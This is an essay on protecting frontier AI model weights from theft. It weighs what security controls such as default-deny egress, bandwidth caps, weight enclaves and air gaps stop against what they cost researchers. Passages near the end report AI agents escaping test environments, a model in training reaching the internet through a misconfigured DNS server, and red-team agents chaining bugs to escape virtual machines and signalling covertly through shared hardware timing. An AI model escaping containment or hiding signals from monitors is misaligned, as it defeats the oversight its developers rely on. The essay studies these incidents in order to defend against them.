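The experts who advised RAND disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They argued most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

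The case for SL3 is that states usually take the easiest route. If most companies leave passwords exposed and firewalls unpatched, a cluster without those weaknesses may stop a state's routine attempts. That argument is much weaker when the weights are valuable enough for a state to plan an operation around them. Two independent layers are a weak defense against an attacker with 50 zero-days, and RAND designed the SL3 benchmark to stop criminals and insiders.

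Pessimists about stopping state operators can cite RAND's list of breaches at several US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear program, all of which had far stronger reasons for secrecy than an ordinary company. But those attackers mostly needed documents, hacking tools or a way to damage machinery. Someone stealing a large model has to move hundreds of gigabytes, and a physical limit on the connection restricts that transfer however skilled the thief is. The pessimists' case is therefore stronger for research ideas and encryption keys, which can be sent out in seconds, than for weights.

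### Stopping a state and raising its cost

A control can be worth having against a state even if it doesn't stop the theft, because it may force the state to use more zero-days, take longer or send people.

| Control | Against a state working only over the network | What the state can try next |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Delays | A flaw in the kernel, driver or hypervisor |
| Default-deny egress with a proxy | Delays | A flaw in the firewall, or a permitted site |
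| Bandwidth cap set in software | Delays | An account that can raise the cap |
| Bandwidth cap in hardware, on every exit | Delays, often by months | A smaller model, or someone who carries out a drive |
| Weight enclave on an air-gapped network | Stops, while the gap holds | Recruited staff, portable storage, tampered equipment |

The attacker can choose the route, so the overall verdict is "delays" even for the last row. These verdicts rest on reasoning and expert opinion, because no such facility is known to exist and no state theft from one is publicly known.

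Raising the cost of an attack is harder than it looks because states reuse their exploits. RAND warns that one more operation costs them far less than developing the exploit did. A flaw worth $2 million may cost almost nothing to use again. But each use risks discovery, after which the software's maker can patch the flaw and the state loses it everywhere. Good monitoring therefore raises the cost of an attack even when it detects the attack too late to prevent theft of the weights. A state may decide not to risk five of its best exploits on one company if a competitor's model is nearly as good and less well protected.

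Forcing a state to recruit insiders makes an attack harder in a different way. A recruit can change their mind, report the approach or get arrested, and a state can't try a thousand employees as easily as a thousand servers. Even so, RAND's experts gave bribery the highest feasibility score for top-priority state operations, meaning a better than 80 percent chance of success against an average technology company. An air gap therefore adds little protection if one administrator can still copy the weights alone, because the state can try to recruit that administrator.

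RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A company has much less protection from a government willing to use police, courts or soldiers on its own territory. Such a government doesn't need a zero-day if it can order the company to hand over the weights.

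## What tighter controls cost research, and where to stop

Almost every control that slows a thief also slows some legitimate research. An air-gapped cluster that almost nobody may enter would protect model weights well, but its researchers would finish few experiments. A company therefore has to estimate how much research time a control takes up as well as which attackers it stops, and there is little published evidence on research time.

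### Where the time goes

The most obvious effect of tighter controls is that researchers have to wait. A researcher who needs a dataset from a new site has to request an exception, and someone has to read the request. The researcher can do other work during a two-day wait, but the wait can delay an experiment until the GPUs set aside for it have gone to another team. The one-week delay on new package versions usually does less harm, because last week's version is nearly always good enough.

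Default-deny egress also cuts jobs off from outside tools, such as hosted dashboards and coding assistants that send code to their vendor. The company can run its own versions inside the cluster, but its engineers have to maintain them, and researchers may like them less.

Debugging slows down when researchers can't log in to the machine where a job failed. Suppose a repair takes ten attempts of two minutes each, or 20 minutes in total. If every new version first needs half an hour of testing and signing, the same repair takes more than five hours.

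Computing capacity goes unused when teams can't move their checkpoints. A team with a 2-terabyte checkpoint in one building can't use idle GPUs in another if the only connection is a slow, capped link. The team has to wait for local GPUs or send the checkpoint on a drive.

Secrecy rules hinder research in ways that logs don't record. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* relays a report that only pre-approved staff could discuss OpenAI's o1 model in shared office areas during its development. Under such a rule, someone who has already solved a problem may never hear that a colleague has the same one.

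Staff who dislike the rules may also leave for a competitor with fewer of them. Others stay and work around the rules, which weakens the company's security and wastes time.

Small delays add up across a large staff. If 500 researchers each lost 20 minutes a day to security controls, the company would lose about 167 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 21 researchers working eight-hour days.

The average can hide large differences between researchers. If 450 of those researchers lose nothing and the other 50 lose 3 hours and 20 minutes each, the total is the same, but the remedy is different. The 50 probably share a problem, such as a missing debugging tool, and fixing it could recover most of the lost time without weakening any control.

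When a firewall blocks a job, the idle GPUs can cost more than the idle researchers. Suppose a job reserves 1,000 GPUs at midnight, stops ten minutes later because the firewall blocks a download, and keeps its reservation until someone notices at eight in the morning. The company has lost nearly 8,000 GPU-hours to one missing allowlist entry. A check that tries every destination before the job starts would have found the problem in seconds.

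### What OpenAI's restrictions have cost

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described a default-deny egress policy with an allowlist for the company's research systems in June 2024, though SiliconANGLE presented the measure as new in July 2025. OpenAI has released several leading models since June 2024, so the policy is at least compatible with fast research. It still takes effort, and how much depends on how many destinations researchers need and how quickly staff approve new ones.

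In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter isolation that year caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." After its agents broke out of a test environment in July, the company stopped using its leading models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

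OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Safety and alignment work moved to the stricter environments first, and in mid-August many workloads for its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move.

A second stoppage followed after a model in training got online through a misconfigured DNS server on September 20, and OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). Its most advanced models now train with a cached copy of the web, which they can search and browse without a live connection. Full isolation isn't possible yet, because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them.

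OpenAI introduced these restrictions mainly to contain its own models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. But a researcher whose job can't reach the internet loses the same amount of time whether the restriction is meant to stop a thief or a model.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in all, about 7 percent of a year. If they had stopped every project, the loss would have equaled 33 minutes per researcher per working day for a year. They stopped only part of the research, so the true figure is lower. Weak controls can also lead to lost research time, and a company that compares a new control's delays with a baseline of no delays leaves out the risk of an enforced stop.

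Most of what OpenAI describes is the one-time burden of changing systems in a hurry. The August post also gives a figure for one ongoing burden. Monitoring software that looks for dangerous behavior uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches. That figure is a poor guide to the burden of a sandbox or a firewall, which may need little extra computing power but a lot of people's time.

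### What Anthropic has reported

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. As a result, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

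If each of the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this, the effort took about 30 person-years, not counting the researchers' time. Default-deny egress was only one item on a long list, so its share of that time could be small.

Anthropic has also begun to test the drawbacks of an isolated network. In May, it doubted that such networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the project's first phase from May to September so staff could work on ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

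By October 19 Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it gave no figure. It said it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments soon, so it evidently no longer considers isolation impractical for every kind of work.

This is the right experiment, but it will probably underestimate the harm to research. Running a workload in a prototype can show that it takes longer or that a tool is missing, but not whether researchers will have found workarounds or taken other jobs a year later. Anthropic also built the prototypes without matching physical security, so the results will leave out the time people spend traveling to a secure room and working there without their phones.

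Expert opinion doesn't fill the gap, because the specialists RAND consulted offered judgments rather than measurements, and they sometimes disagreed significantly.

Secure environments for health records and government statistics are partly comparable. Researchers there typically analyze the data on a remote system and can't download it. Before a table or graph leaves, staff check that it doesn't identify anyone. The operators can measure the delay from the times of each request and release. An AI company could do the same for its export service, but their waiting times would be a poor estimate of its own, because an AI team can produce thousands of result files in a night and a health study may need only a few dozen tables checked.

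A company can get better numbers by testing a new control on its own staff. It could apply the control to a randomly chosen half of its research teams for two months, then compare how many experiments each half completes, how long requests wait, and how many jobs fail because of a blocked connection. It should also search both halves for stray copies of the weights. New copies on rented machines would count against the control, even if the restricted teams worked just as fast.

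### Five configurations of the example cluster

The example cluster can start with open internet access and add controls in four stages, each keeping the earlier controls. The table lists the attacker tier that each stage newly affects and the routes it leaves open.

| Configuration | Next tier affected | Added burden | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | None | None from the network | Nearly every way out |
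| Default-deny egress with a package mirror | Careless staff and generic malicious packages | Exception requests, delayed packages, fewer outside tools | Laptops, permitted sites, staff who can read the weights |
| No direct weight access | Opportunistic insiders | Slower debugging, engineers to maintain the permitted interface | Administrators, interface engineers, code and ideas |
| Capped enclave with two-party authorization | Privileged insiders acting alone | Approvals at all hours, signed code, checkpoints that rarely move | Colluding staff, patient states, keys and ideas |
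| Air gap | States working only over the network | Internal copies of outside tools, secure rooms, screening of incoming data | Recruited staff, portable drives, tampered equipment, ideas |

Researchers with open internet access lose no time to a firewall. Even then, a company should at least run packages in a container without weights or credentials, which leaves a malicious package little to steal and barely inconveniences researchers.

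Of the controls in the table, default-deny egress with a mirror gives the most protection for the staff time it takes. It prevents most careless uploads and interrupts most generic malware. Suppose the cluster's 500 researchers make 40 exception requests a week, and each takes an hour of the researcher's time and half an hour of a reviewer's. That comes to 60 hours a week, or the work of one and a half full-time people.

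The mirror also needs protection, since it can usually reach the internet when ordinary jobs can't. After the July incident, OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that taking over one supporting service would not by itself give an attacker unauthorized internet access. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and researchers would hardly notice changes like these.

Removing direct access to the weights slows research much more, and affects some researchers more than others. A researcher who only sends questions to a model may prefer a well-built interface to managing checkpoint files. Someone who studies the model's internal workings may lose half a day whenever the interface lacks an operation they need. If 300 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day and ten engineers maintain the interface, the company loses the work of about 19 people. These numbers are invented too,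 but they suggest that one more interface engineer could save far more time than a faster exception form.

A capped enclave with two-party authorization adds fewer delays for most researchers but needs many more staff. Separate teams have to administer storage and the network, and an approver has to be available when something fails at night. The burden is greatest for researchers whose own code must run beside the weights. A company can reduce it by reviewing a general-purpose analysis tool once and letting researchers change its settings without another review.

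An air gap affects everyone who works on the isolated network. If it takes 45 minutes a day from each of the 500 researchers, the company loses the equivalent of 47 full-time researchers, not counting anyone it hires to screen incoming data. Some work may become impossible, such as training one model across sites that can exchange large files only on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative in which the sites could exchange model updates on physical media once a day. Current training methods often exchange updates every few seconds, so this would require a different approach to training.

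OpenAI's cached web makes one part of an air gap, cutting off the live web, look more practical. For many tasks, models and the people who work with them can use a large internal copy of the web instead of a live connection. The copy goes out of date, and it can't support tests that depend on a live outside service.

The growing use of AI agents as researchers could make isolation either less or more disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a model's value to come from research inside the company and less from serving customers. An isolated network interferes less with that business, because the most valuable model no longer needs a public connection. But agents that work all night can make far more requests than human reviewers can answer. A company that relies on agents needs rules that software can apply automatically, such as allowing any package that has been public for a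 week, and should reserve human approval for changes that affect the weights.

### Choosing what to tighten next

A company should first decide which attacker tier matters for each model. A small model that nobody would pay to steal may need protection only from careless staff and malicious packages, while the company's most capable unreleased model may need protection from states. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the company has made it public. Researchers can therefore work on open models with ordinary controls, and much early debugging doesn't need a secret model.

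Strict rules for the whole cluster burden 500 people with controls that perhaps 50 of them need. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes a narrower approach, in which OpenAI used approval by several people, private network links and extra egress restrictions to protect unreleased weights, while trying to keep the wider research infrastructure flexible.

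A narrow boundary protects the weights only if every copy stays inside it. The company has to find old checkpoints and forgotten copies first, because even the strictest enclave doesn't protect a copy on an ordinary disk outside it.

Inside the boundary, if the company adds controls that take another hour of researchers' time, those controls should target the weakest step of the theft. To see why, let a, b, c and d be the chances that an attacker can, respectively, run code, reach the weights, move them out, and finish before anyone responds. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of a complete theft is then P = a × b × c × d.

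Suppose a dishonest researcher can certainly run code, has a 90 percent chance of reaching the weights, a 20 percent chance of getting them past the firewall, and a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance of stealing the weights is then 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9 percent.

Halving any of these chances halves P, so the company should choose the one it can halve with the least disruption to researchers. Cutting the firewall figure from 20 to 10 percent might mean blocking sites that researchers use every day, while cutting the chance of reaching the weights from 90 to 45 percent might take only an afternoon of deleting old permissions. The weakest step is usually the easiest to improve because it still has simple fixes left to make.

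The formula can mislead if one change affects several steps. For example, an administrator who can disable both the firewall and the alarm raises c and d together.

Anthropic reasoned similarly in May when it postponed the isolated network to fix many ordinary weaknesses, on the principle that security depends on the weakest link. This made sense in the near term, since an air gap does little good if attackers can still find a forgotten account with access to the weights.

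After each change, the company should test the cluster again, because closing one route leaves another as the weakest point. OpenAI did this before relying on its new training environment. Constantin reported that OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to attack the defenses and used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents chained several bugs to escape from small virtual machines. Others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware.

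OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several open-source sandboxing projects, and began monitoring the hidden signals. It found no easy escape from the sandbox that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Tests by AI agents use computing power rather than researchers' time, which makes frequent retesting easier to justify. The tests should also include real staff accounts, because agents attacking from inside a sandbox won't discover that managers can approve their own requests.

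### When to stop

A control is worth adding if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Nobody knows the chance of a theft precisely, but a company can instead estimate how bad a theft would have to be for the control to be worth adding.

In the invented example, the control costs the work of 21 people, or $10.5 million a year at $500,000 per person. If it cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 1 percent, it pays for itself when a theft would cause more than $1.05 billion in harm. If a second control costs the same but cuts the chance only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the harm would have to exceed $10.5 billion. A company that estimates the harm at $3 billion should add the first control but not the second.

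The harm is hard to estimate too. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. But training cost is a poor measure of the loss, because the company still has its model after a theft. It loses its lead over competitors and its control over who uses the model. RAND also counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. That is too few to calculate a rate for any one company, but enough to show that the chance isn't zero.

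Much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company. If someone used the weights to attack a hospital, the company would probably pay only part of the cost. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore stop tightening controls too early. RAND warns that when companies plan in private, one security team's unusual view of the threats could have consequences far beyond its own company. Outsiders can check the reasoning only if the company tells them which tier of attacker it is trying to stop and what harm it assumed.

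Companies also tend to stop tightening controls too early because the friction is easier to see than the thefts prevented. Researchers complain about a slow approval the day it happens. Keeping a record of what each control blocked helps somewhat, although most blocked events will be honest mistakes.

A company should remove controls as well as add them. If a daily approval hasn't changed any decision in a year, and testers can get around it in ten minutes, researchers would be better off without it. The time saved can go toward a control that works. Rare emergency controls need a different standard, because a hardware cap that has never interrupted a theft may still be the last barrier to one.

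### The case for starting early

The stopping rule has a serious weakness. It is based on whether a control is worthwhile now, but some controls take years to build. If a secure facility takes three years to build and becomes worthwhile only in the third, a company that follows the rule will start three years late.

Thiergart and colleagues base their draft standard on this argument, and the dates strengthen it. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The draft standard aims to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029. If both are right, companies will hold models that justify the strongest protection a year or more before that protection exists.

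The main objection is that early spending could be wasted. The draft is a first version, and Thiergart and colleagues say that new evidence may change its requirements. A company might build secure rooms for a style of training that researchers have abandoned by the time the rooms open. Money and security staff are also limited, and the same engineers could instead close routes that ordinary criminals can use today.

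Preparing for a control slows research much less than switching it on, which answers part of the objection. Designing a building for later shielding, or negotiating with a chip supplier, takes money and a few specialists but doesn't slow 500 researchers. The draft reflects this by calling for companies to be ready to activate SL5 within six months, rather than to work under it from the start. Suppose the preparations cost $200 million and there is a one-in-five chance that the company will need them. They are worth buying if, when needed, they would prevent more than $1 billion in harm.

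Preparation has to include doing some real research behind an air gap, though. A company that first tries this during an emergency will discover all its missing tools at once, much as OpenAI had to examine its workloads one by one in August. A team of 20 working normally in an isolated environment for a few months could find many of those problems while the other 480 researchers carry on as before.
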